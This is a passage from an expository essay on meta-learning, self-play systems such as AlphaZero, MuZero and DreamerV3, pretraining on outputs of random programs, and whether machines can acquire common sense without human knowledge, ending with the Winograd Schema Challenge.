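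ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that such tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. OpenAI has since launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, November 2026).

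*Continual-ARC* (2026) argues that the ARC tests measure learning only once, within a single episode, so they can't distinguish a memorised answer from a more abstract skill. It proposes a long stream of tasks that includes new examples of earlier rules, scored by how much feedback the system uses on each task. A system that is learning to learn should need less feedback as the stream goes on.

### Two loops

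Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means using experience of many tasks to become faster at learning new ones. It has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the learner works on a single task. In the outer loop, something compares how well the inner learning went on many tasks and adjusts the way it works. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable part of the learner, such as its prior, and $A_\theta(D_i)$ for what it concludes from the data $D_i$ of task $i$, then the outer loop looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

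$$\sum_i L_i\big(A_\theta(D_i)\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the error on *new* examples from task $i$. The outer loop therefore rewards quick and accurate learning and not the memorising of any one task.

Take a learner that draws marbles from a series of bags. The marbles are black or white, and although the learner doesn't know it yet, all the marbles in any one bag have the same colour. Suppose its prior for the share of black marbles in a bag is a Beta($a$, $a$) distribution. After $M$ black and $N$ white marbles, the probability that the next one is black is

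$$\frac{M+a}{M+N+2a}$$

With $a=1$ this is Laplace's rule, which treats every mixture as equally likely. After one black marble, it gives a probability of 2/3, or 0.67, that the next is black. A smaller $a$ puts more weight on bags that are nearly all one colour. With $a=0.1$, one black marble raises the probability to 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. A learner with the uniform prior would need to draw ten black marbles in a row to be equally confident.

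The outer loop can find the better value of $a$ from the bags. Under the uniform prior ($a=1$), the probability of drawing ten black marbles in a row from a new bag is 1/11, or about 0.09. With $a=0.1$ it is about 0.38, roughly 4.2 times as high. Ten white marbles give the same ratio. After five bags that each yield ten marbles of one colour, the evidence favours $a=0.1$ over $a=1$ by more than 1,300 to 1.

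This learner has learned an abstract pattern, that marbles from one bag tend to match, and it uses this to decide how much to infer from the first marble. It has not learned which colour to expect, so it still gives black a probability of 0.5 for the first marble from a new bag. Expecting marbles to match is a disadvantage when a bag turns out to be mixed. After one black marble, the learner with $a=0.1$ gives white a probability of only 0.08, much lower than the other learner does. But after one marble of each colour, both learners are back at 0.5.

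### From monkeys to a learning rule found by machine

The psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys doing something very similar in *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949). He gave a monkey a choice between two different objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The food stayed with the same object throughout a problem, while the objects swapped places at random. Harlow then brought out a new pair for the next problem. Eight monkeys worked through 344 of these problems.

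A monkey's first choice in each problem could only be a guess. In the early problems its second choice was not much better, and it learned the answer slowly over many trials. By the end, the monkeys were right on the second trial well over 90% of the time. Over hundreds of pairs, they had in effect learned to stay with an object if it had food under it and switch if it didn't. They could apply this to a new pair after a single trial, even though nothing they knew about the old objects helped.

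The monkeys' brains supplied the outer loop, and Harlow could not change how it worked. Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that could change their own outer loop. In his thesis *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), he proposed evolving programs, then evolving the programs that modify those programs, and so on. Eurisko was an earlier attempt to do something similar with heuristics. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt later collected work on simpler versions in the book *Learning to Learn* (1998). Their test for learning to learn became standard. A system passes if its performance on each task improves both with experience of that task and with the number of tasks.

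The inner loop can work without changing the learner's weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, trained a neural network on a version of Harlow's problems and then froze its weights. Given new pairs of pictures, the network still learned the right choice from the first trial. It kept the result of that trial in its changing internal activity, much as a person might keep it in mind.

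Language models do this on a much larger scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes pretraining as an outer loop and "in-context learning" as an inner loop, in which the model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt. For instance, given the definition of an invented word, GPT-3 could use it sensibly in a sentence. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but much text contains patterns that continue, so a model predicts better if it learns quickly from context. Training on artificial data can produce the same ability.

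People wrote the outer loop's rule for GPT-3 and for Wang and colleagues' network, and the inner way of learning arose inside each network during training. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a machine find a separate inner rule that could train new agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. It chooses actions and makes predictions, and its learning rule determines how both change after each stretch of play. Researchers normally write that rule and decide what the agent should predict, such as its total future reward.

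Oh and colleagues used a second neural network, the "meta-network", to set targets for the agent's learning. Its inputs are the agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards. In the inner loop, the agent is adjusted to come closer to the targets. In the outer loop, the researchers' program traces how the targets affected the agents' later rewards and adjusts the meta-network to increase the rewards of agents that learn from it. Some of the agents' predictions had no meaning at the start, and the meta-network's training determined how they were used. During this training, a population of agents played 57 Atari video games.

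The researchers then froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents. They scored each game so that 0 means random play and 1 means the level of a human tester. After they left out the best and worst quarters of the results, the average score was 13.86, higher than any published rule had achieved on these games. The rule also beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 other games not used to discover it. On NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, it would have come third among more than 40 teams in a 2021 competition, although it used no special knowledge of the game.

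Finding the best rule took about 600 million steps in each Atari game, only about three times what researchers normally use to train one agent. But people designed both networks, chose the method for adjusting them, supplied the rewards and defined what some of the predictions meant. An agent that uses the new rule also starts each game with no knowledge of it. Agents usually train on 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of non-stop play, whereas people pick up most of these games in minutes because they already have knowledge that the better learning rule did not replace.

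### The Gödel machine

In every system described so far, some outermost part stays fixed. In 2003, Schmidhuber removed that restriction with the Gödel machine, a design that could rewrite any of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the world in whatever way its designers first chose, and the other searches for proofs about the machine itself. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite of the machine's code would lead to more expected reward than continuing to search, the machine makes the rewrite.

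Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit of reward an hour. A rewrite would take 10 hours and raise the rate to 1.2. The machine would then earn 990 × 1.2 = 1,188 units instead of 1,000. To justify the change, it must prove that the rate would rise to 1.2 and that it wouldn't do better by waiting for another rewrite. Because the comparison covers the whole remaining lifetime, the machine accepts only changes that are worth making in the long run, if its assumptions are true.

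Those assumptions make the design less self-sufficient than it sounds. The designers must give the machine axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, its goal and how its environment behaves, or how probable the different possibilities are. If the axioms include little about the environment, the machine can prove very little about which rewrites of its code will help. It might still prove that a new sorting routine gives the same output in less time. But a rewrite that makes a household robot more careful with glasses helps only if glasses break, which the machine must derive from its axioms and observations. Stronger axioms allow more proofs, but they require people to supply a theory of the world.

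Proofs are also very hard to find. Programmers struggle to prove that even modest programs do what they should, and the Gödel machine must prove facts about its own future in a complicated world. Many good rewrites will have no short proof, and some will have no proof at all. The machine does not use these rewrites, however well they would work. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself usefully on a wide range of real tasks. Most later work on self-modifying programs tests changes instead of proving that they help, which gives up the guarantee a proof would provide.

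### Common sense under another name

The mathematician Jonathan Baxter worked out in the late 1990s what a learner can gain from other tasks. He imagined an "environment" that produces related tasks at random. The learner sees examples from $n$ of them and uses these to choose an inductive bias that suits them all. Leaving out constants, the number of examples it needs for each task is about

$$a+\frac{b}{n}$$

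where $a$ is the number it would need if it already had the right bias, and $b$ is the cost of finding that bias. With $a=10$ and $b=1{,}000$, a learner with a single task needs 1,010 examples. With a hundred tasks it needs 20 for each, and with any number of tasks it still needs at least 10.

Baxter also showed that if the learner has seen enough tasks, the bias will probably suit new tasks too, but only if they come from the same environment. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to do without common sense. If the environment is the everyday world, a good bias will favour theories in which objects last, causes come before effects and other creatures have aims. A system that learns to learn there will end up assuming these things, which are common-sense knowledge. Baxter's result does not guarantee that a bias learned in a very different environment would help in the everyday world.

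Chollet's categories show how hard it is to separate the ability to learn from knowledge. He distinguishes "meta-learning priors", which govern how we learn, from "knowledge priors" about the world. He lists assumptions about causes and about continuity in space and time as meta-learning priors, but the assumption that objects persist as a knowledge prior. In a footnote he admits that the boundary is subjective, since knowledge helps us acquire skills, and that our ability to find our way around could belong to either category. The choice matters because he considers meta-learning priors part of intelligence but thinks a fair test must control for knowledge priors. Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues put adaptability first but conclude that it calls for a model with strong assumptions about the world.

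The best reply is that an abstract bias can be useful where the facts it was learned from are not. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) taught 17-month-old children names for a few kinds of object, where objects with the same name had the same shape. After several weeks, the children expected other new names to go with shape too. Outside the laboratory, they also learned names for ordinary objects faster than children who had not had the lessons. The training objects had taught them little about chairs or spoons, but the bias helped with both. It would not help with water or sand, which have no shape of their own.

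The learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered carried over even further, from Atari to NetHack. But a rule's performance still depended on the tasks used to discover it. Rules discovered on more games did better on unfamiliar ones, and a rule discovered in simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari. These results support the idea that learning to learn can produce something more general than a list of facts, provided the tasks are rich and varied enough.

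The reply is therefore an objection to the view that a machine must collect everyday facts before it can learn efficiently. It is a weaker objection to the view that the machine needs some everyday assumptions, because the biases most useful in a kitchen are largely general facts about kitchens. Even the best bias leaves contingent facts to be observed. For example, a learner that has discovered how the bags work still has to draw a marble from each new bag.

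## Systems trained without human knowledge

DeepMind called its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The title is fair in that the program was trained on no human games, but people had supplied the rules of Go, a way of scoring, a search procedure and a neural network suited to a grid. Every later system of this kind also started with something people had supplied, which largely determined what it could learn.

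### Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation follows moves that have led to good positions so far, or that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and the program updates its score for every move along the way. In the opening, the program then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the simulations tried it. Later, it plays the move they tried most often.

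Once the game is over, the program knows the actual result $z$, which is 1 or −1. It also has a record of the share $\pi_a$ of simulations that chose each move. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, it adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

The first term brings the network's estimates closer to the results of finished games. The second brings its move probabilities closer to the share of simulations the search spent on each move. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that it captures a group of stones and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The target for that move is then 0.75. After training, the network gives such moves a higher probability, so the next search starts from better guesses. The game results provide an outside check on this process, because the rules determine who won regardless of what the network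 estimated.

In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores.)

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin attribute this rise in rating, from about 3,700 to over 5,000, to the removal of human games. They are investors in a company that hopes to do the same on a larger scale, and they give the removal too much credit. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version rated 4,858, had almost the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and hand-made features. Most of the rise therefore came with the new design, and removing human help can explain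 only about the last 330 points. That is still impressive, because it means the human games were no longer useful.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later replaced some of them with others. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences taught in a human beginner's first lessons.

Programs of this type also have stranger gaps in their knowledge. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that learned in much the same way. The opponent played poor Go by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15.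 Self-play had given KataGo little practice with such positions, so it had not learned a concept of a surrounded group general enough to cover them.

AlphaZero (2018) applied the same loop to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. In chess it overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after about four hours of training, although thousands of specialised processors were generating games in parallel. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The same method worked for all three games, but DeepMind had to train a separate network from scratch for each, and each network could play only the game it was trained on.

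AlphaZero also needed the rules during its search, to work out the board position after each simulated move. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, learned a model to use instead. The model has three parts. The first turns what the program observes into an internal state. The second takes that state and an action, and predicts the next state and any reward. The third produces move probabilities and an estimate of the result, as in AlphaZero. During training, the program predicts five moves ahead and compares its predictions with what happened. The internal state only has to contain whatever helps to predict rewards, results and good moves, so it need not resemble a board.

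MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, for which nobody had written rules that a search could use. MuZero learned about the rules by playing instead of having them programmed in, but it still relied on the real game to enforce them and to provide the legal moves in the current position and the final result.

The Atari record took about 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of non-stop play. EfficientZero (2021), a descendant of MuZero, did better than a human tester on the typical game after only two hours of play on each of 26 games. This is some of the best evidence that a better learner can make up for missing knowledge, at least when the world is small and gives frequent rewards.

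### Strategy games and Minecraft

The real-time strategy game StarCraft II is much harder to explore. Players can't see the whole map, they command many units at once, and a decision to build a mine may not help them until thousands of actions later. Random play almost never produces a coherent plan, so a learner has little to improve.

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which plays StarCraft II, first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, which was enough to put it above 84% of human players. It then improved in a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. A penalty still discouraged it from straying too far from human play, and it practised following building plans from human games. The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of active players. When DeepMind removed the human data in a smaller experiment, the agents became much weaker.

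OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, learned without human games. It started from random weights and trained by self-play, playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none.

OpenAI's staff helped OpenAI Five in other ways. They gave it small rewards for things that good players try to achieve, such as earning gold and destroying towers, so it could learn that these were useful before a game ended. Hand-written scripts bought most of its equipment. It played with only 17 of the game's more than one hundred heroes. All this is human knowledge of Dota, in a more compact form than recordings of games. The comparison with AlphaStar suggests that a system in a complex world needs some guide to what is worth trying, and that examples are only one way to provide it.

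Minecraft is closer to everyday life, because its world has trees, stone, water and tools. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron one, and then dig deep. An earlier OpenAI system had learned to do this from about 70,000 hours of human video. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2023, was the first to do it without human video.

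DreamerV3 learns a model of its world, somewhat as MuZero does, and practises inside that model. It compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and reward from the last code and action. A second network chooses actions in the sequences the model predicts and learns which actions lead to reward. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, from Atari to simulated robots. In Minecraft it needed up to 100 million steps, about 58 days of continuous play.

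DreamerV3 also had human help in learning to collect diamonds in Minecraft. The researchers rewarded it for each of twelve milestones on the way to the diamond, which nearly amounted to telling it the steps. They also made blocks break much faster than usual, because an agent that acts at random rarely keeps hitting the same block long enough to break it.

DreamerV3 learned that a stone pickaxe breaks things a wooden one can't, but it also learned facts about Minecraft that are false elsewhere. For example, when a player cuts through the trunk of a Minecraft tree, the top stays in the air.

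From about 2020 most researchers turned to language models, which gained broad knowledge of the world all at once from text. Hafner's own Dreamer 4 (2025) obtained diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a model learned from recordings of human players. The older programs are still good evidence of what a learner can do without human examples, but none came close to general intelligence, and they had to be retrained for every new world.

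### Pretraining with no natural data

AlphaZero's self-play teaches it only the game it is playing. In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues tried to use self-play to teach something more general. Their learner practised on the outputs of arbitrary computer programs, which in principle can contain any pattern a computer can produce. They then measured how well it predicted text, pictures and sounds it had never trained on.

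The closest earlier work is *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025), which trained models on the output of random computation. These models could pick up patterns from their context in a variety of real data, and larger models did it better. But the data source did not adapt to the learner.

Cowsik and colleagues trained two transformers from random weights. The *generator* writes short programs for a simple universal computer, and the *learner* predicts their output one byte at a time. The computer has a tape of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Its eight instructions move along the tape, add or subtract one, repeat a loop, and read or print a number. For example, the program `+[.++]` adds one to an empty cell, then repeatedly prints the cell's value and adds two, producing 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The "read" instruction supplies random numbers, so a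 program can also produce partly random data. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator doesn't have to learn to avoid errors.

In each round, the generator proposes programs, the computer runs them and the learner takes one step towards predicting their outputs better. The hard part is deciding which programs to reward. The researchers' first idea, rewarding outputs that the learner found difficult, fails because a stream of random bytes is as difficult as possible to predict and teaches the learner nothing.

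Their solution compares two directions. One is the gradient, $\nabla L(y)$, which describes how the learner's weights would have to change to predict the output $y$ better. The other is $\delta\theta$, the difference between the learner's weights now and its weights halfway back through training. In round 1,000, for instance, it covers everything since round 500. The reward is

$$r=\left|\nabla L(y)\cdot P\,\delta\theta\right|$$

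where $P$ adjusts for the size of step that the training method takes for each weight. If the learner has already mastered an output, its gradient is close to zero and so is the reward. Random bytes produce a large gradient, but it should point in a direction that has little to do with past progress. The reward is high for outputs that the learner can't yet predict but that build on what it has recently been learning.

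The choice of reward made a large difference. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte, where blind guessing scores 8 and lower is better. On web text, a learner with a million parameters scored 5.34 with this reward, 5.96 when they shuffled the rewards among the programs, and 7.40 when they instead rewarded the measured drop in the learner's error. When they reversed the sign of the reward, so that the generator avoided useful programs, the learner scored 10.62, much worse than guessing.

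### How well it predicts

The largest learners had just under 25 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. Each run lasted for up to 34.36 billion tokens, which here means bytes of program output. As the researchers spent more computing power $C$ on self-play, the loss on natural data fell along a smooth curve,

$$L=E+AC^{-b}$$

where $E$ is the level at which the curve flattens out. With $b=0.123$, their figure for text, ten times as much computing power removes about 25% of whatever loss remains above $E$.

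The table lists these exponents beside published ones for models trained on the same kind of data. It also lists the losses of the million-parameter learner and of a learner that practised on programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

| Data | $b$, self-play | $b$, natural data | Loss, self-play | Loss, fixed random programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 5.34 | 7.75 |
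| Small photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Speech (8-bit audio) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 | 4.16 | 7.92 |

By this measure, self-play improves about as steadily as ordinary training, and sometimes faster. But the exponent describes only how quickly a model approaches its floor, which can be very high.

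The learner's loss on text was 5.34 bits per byte, worse than the 4.5 to 5 that a fixed table of English character frequencies would score on ordinary text. Transformer-XL (2019), a 41-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, reached 1.06 on Wikipedia articles. On the photographs, the learner scored 5.96, compared with 2.92 for PixelCNN++ (2017), which trained on pictures from the same collection. Both models are much larger than the learner, which has one million parameters, and larger self-play learners did improve on its scores.

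DNA has the most striking exponent, but some of the improvement probably comes from simple patterns. The file uses eight symbols, for the four bases in upper and lower case. A learner that picked up only this would score 3 bits, almost exactly what the fixed random programs achieved. If it also picked up that the case rarely changes from one letter to the next, it could get close to 2 bits without learning anything about genes. The self-play learner scored 2.29 bits, slightly worse than that.

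The comparison with fixed random programs is the strongest part of the experiment. The fixed distribution favours short programs, as Solomonoff induction does, and in principle contains everything the generator could find, but training on it produced far slower improvement. The researchers drew 164 million programs from it and found many arithmetic sequences, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences with a reasonably long period. The trained generators had found all four by round 512. At the same sampling rate, the fixed distribution would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to do the same.

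To check that the generator was improving, the researchers also trained fresh learners on programs from different stages. Later programs contained more structure that a small model could extract, and learners trained on them predicted text, sound and pictures better.

People can still design better practice material for a particular purpose. Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with training on strings from randomly generated grammars, in which phrases contain other phrases, as they do in language. Training on the grammars gave better results on text and code, but self-play did much better on pictures, music and speech.

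The learner also acquired some ability to learn from context. In one test, the researchers showed it pairs of numbers, each followed by their sum (restarting from 0 after 255), and asked it for the sum of a new pair, without changing its weights. At first it guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones, and after several mistakes its predictions became very uncertain. After about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after eight it got the upper half too. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on reversing a string, recalling pairs from a list and keeping track of a stack of items. Learners trained on the fixed programs or the grammars could not do all of these tasks.

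### Structure without facts

"Zero data" needs two qualifications. First, the researchers used the learner's losses on web text and DNA to choose settings such as learning rates and batch sizes. This slightly inflates the results for text and DNA, but natural data never changed the weights directly, and choosing the best of a thousand settings conveys at most 10 bits of information. Second, they added ten shortcuts to the programming language for common human programming operations, such as clearing a cell. The fixed random programs had the same shortcuts, so these can't explain why self-play did better.

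The researchers explain their results by splitting what a model learns from natural data into two parts. One is universal structure, such as repetition, nesting and copying, which turns up in many kinds of data. The other is contingent information about one particular world. If $N$ is the size of the model, $F$ the amount of contingent information (the facts) it has received and $S$ the amount of universal structure, their suggestion amounts to

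$$L=E+k_1N^{-p}+k_2F^{-q}+k_3S^{-s}$$

where the $k$s, $p$, $q$ and $s$ are positive constants. Self-play can shrink the last term as far as computing power allows. It can't touch the third term, which acts as a higher floor. (The formula can't be exact, because with no contingent information at all that term would be infinite.) Since self-play improves about as fast as training on natural data, they suggest cautiously that a good part of what ordinary models gain from more data is universal structure.

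If they are right, this helps the case for self-teaching, because a system could acquire general habits of prediction before it encountered real-world data, without anyone supplying them. There is already some direct evidence that these habits are useful. A model of 24.4 million parameters that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound to finish learning from it, compared with 496 million for one that began from scratch. For the photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. But by the end of training the two models had nearly the same loss, and the self-play had used far more tokens than it saved.

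The experiment does not show that everyday knowledge can emerge this way. Nothing in the learner's training connects the word "glass" with breaking, or even makes those five letters more likely than any others. The learner could use such a fact if it appeared in the context, which holds 4,096 bytes, or roughly 700 English words. Cowsik and colleagues accept this limit, and write that facts about a particular world "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world". They also leave open whether their results would hold for larger models.

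The test also doesn't cover every kind of universal structure. Many possible worlds probably contain physical objects that hold together as they move, and many could contain other minds, but both could be hard to discover from short programs that print bytes. The learner's progress on pictures shows that it found some regularities that pictures share with programs, but at nearly 6 bits per byte, it is unlikely to have found objects.

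### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton want AI systems to get their facts from interaction. In their April 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argued that AI was about to outgrow human data. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises their reasons, which are that high-quality human data will run out and that it can't contain discoveries people have not made yet.

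Silver and Sutton describe an agent that has one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. A health agent might follow someone's sleep for months. The agent acts on its surroundings, judges its actions by their effects, and plans with a model of what will happen next. They also argue that a system that learns to reason from human texts inherits the errors of the period when those texts were written. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a storm by the moods of spirits, and it would need to test that explanation against the world to reject it.

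The essay is less radical than some summaries suggest. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and went on to produce 100 million more. AlphaProof went beyond the human proofs it started with, but its results don't show that those proofs were unnecessary.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company committed to the stricter version. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes its aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Huang and Lin say the system is meant to learn everything from basic movement to language and science, without pretraining or imitation. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human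 data to a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable fuel.

Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round in April, Europe's largest ever at that stage, at a valuation of $5 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, invested and offered access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In September the company hired Junhyuk Oh, who led the search for a machine-made learning rule, to run its reinforcement learning work. Three of its new staff had worked on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how much human games can matter. The company does not appear to have published any results yet, and its funding shows only what investors expect.

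Sutton and Khurram Javed started Oak Lab in July 2026. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that they hope one day to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

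The abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, a NeurIPS talk, describes a proposed design called Oak in which every part keeps learning. Each weight has its own learning speed, which the system adjusts as it goes. The agent builds its own concepts in a cycle. It constructs a new feature of its situation, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns how to do so, learns what usually happens when it does, and uses this knowledge in its plans. An agent in a kitchen might form the concept of "holding something", practise getting hold of things, and then plan in terms of picking up a cup instead of moving each finger.

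Much of this is still a plan. The blogger galtay's notes on Sutton's 2025 talk list Sutton's own estimates of progress, which include "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal" and steps that must wait until others are finished. Oak Lab's first research post, covered in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, compares a new learning method, NetworkIDBD, with the standard one. A better learning method would be useful, but it would still be far from an agent that learns for itself how the everyday world works.

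### Whose knowledge is in the simulator?

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a place to make errors, and a simulator is cheaper and safer than a real kitchen. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Whoever builds that world must know things about the real one. If programmers write a simulator in which glasses break, an agent that learns from it that glass is brittle has learned this indirectly from the programmers.

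This objection holds for facts about the world. By the data-processing inequality, an agent trained only in a simulator can't have more information about the world than the simulator and its own design contained. If the simulator's designers were wrong about something, the agent will learn their mistake, just as DreamerV3 could learn from Minecraft that treetops float.

The objection is much weaker against knowledge that follows from the facts. The designers of a chess program need to know only the rules, and AlphaZero learned a great deal that its designers didn't know. Engineers can program the laws of motion without knowing how to juggle, and an agent might discover ways of juggling that no person has tried. For skills of this kind, an agent can learn more from a simulator than the simulator's makers understood.

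A simulator that people write still can't be both empty of their knowledge and a good source of common sense. Cowsik and colleagues' universal computer contains almost no human knowledge of the world, and their learner ended up knowing almost nothing about it. An agent would learn much more from a detailed simulated kitchen, but mostly because people had built what they know into it.

An agent can avoid the trade-off by learning its simulator from real observations. In 2022 Philipp Wu, Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues ran Dreamer on a four-legged robot without a ready-made simulator. The robot started on its back, and within an hour it had learned to roll over, stand up and walk. People had designed its reward and sometimes had to move it when it ran out of room, but it learned for itself how its legs and the floor behaved, which is a very small piece of knowledge about the physical world.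 Falls do little harm to such a robot, but letting one learn about traffic or knives in the same way would be much harder.

Sutton and Javed object to simulators for a different reason. They extend their big world hypothesis to simulators, which they think are also far too small, and Sequoia Capital reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Cowsik and colleagues, by contrast, present their self-generated data as an extension of Sutton's own "Bitter Lesson", his 2019 argument that general methods that use more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

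The claim about size must be true if taken literally, because a computer is a small part of the world it would have to copy. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this that an agent in such a world can't find the best way to behave.

An incomplete simulator can still be useful. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The engineers could not reproduce real friction and rubber exactly, so they randomly varied the cube's size, the friction and many other properties to make the network handle a wide range of conditions. The real hand then had modest success without any practice on a real cube, solving 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones.

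Randomly varying the details of a simulation works when engineers know roughly what can vary. It is less promising for social common sense, because nobody can list all the ways people might react to a broken glass. A simulated owner forgives the cat only because somebody wrote that in or a model learned it from human behaviour. Sutton's claim is therefore most convincing for the knowledge that depends most on people.

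Sutton's premise that the world is much larger than any agent also creates a problem for his own programme, because one agent's experience would then cover very little of the world, however well it learns. Adults learned most of what they know about dangerous roads, poisonous plants or foreign customs from people who had encountered them. Sutton can reply that an agent needs to know only its own part of the world and can keep learning as that part changes. That may be enough for a useful agent, but a generally intelligent one would have to cope with many parts of the world, and it would get to know them much faster if it could also learn from the people who already live there.

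## Self-improvement that starts from human text

Language models learn from text that people have written. Almost every self-improving system with any breadth now starts from such a model, so its results depend on what the model had already learned from that text.

### How predicting text teaches common sense

During pretraining, a model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. If the model assigned that token a probability of $p$, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits.

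Suppose the next word after "The glass hit the tiles, so she went to get a" is "broom". A model that has learned only which nouns often follow "get a" might give "broom" a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a loss of about 10 bits. A model that has also learned that glass breaks on tiles and that people sweep up the pieces might give it 1 in 5, for a loss of 2.3 bits. The same knowledge helps with passages about vases, windows and dropped plates. One pattern that fits all these passages takes up less of the model than a separate memory of each, so training tends to favour it.

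Human text is a distorted sample of what happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, found more mentions of murder than of breathing or blinking in a large collection of text. A model can correct for some of this distortion because writers treat murder as shocking and rarely comment on blinking.

Learning common sense from text also takes a lot of text. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) compared language models trained on anywhere from 1 million to about 30 billion words. The models learned most of their grammar from the first 10 to 100 million words, but needed billions to do well on tasks that call for common sense. Children usually hear fewer than 100 million words before their teens. But they also learn by seeing, touching and asking questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much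 of the gap comes from a better way of learning.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as an alternative to Turing's imitation game. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. What is too small?

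In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. Levesque also wanted questions that a program could not answer by counting which words occur together. People answer easily because they know that a container has to be bigger than what goes into it, so a machine would seem to need that knowledge too.

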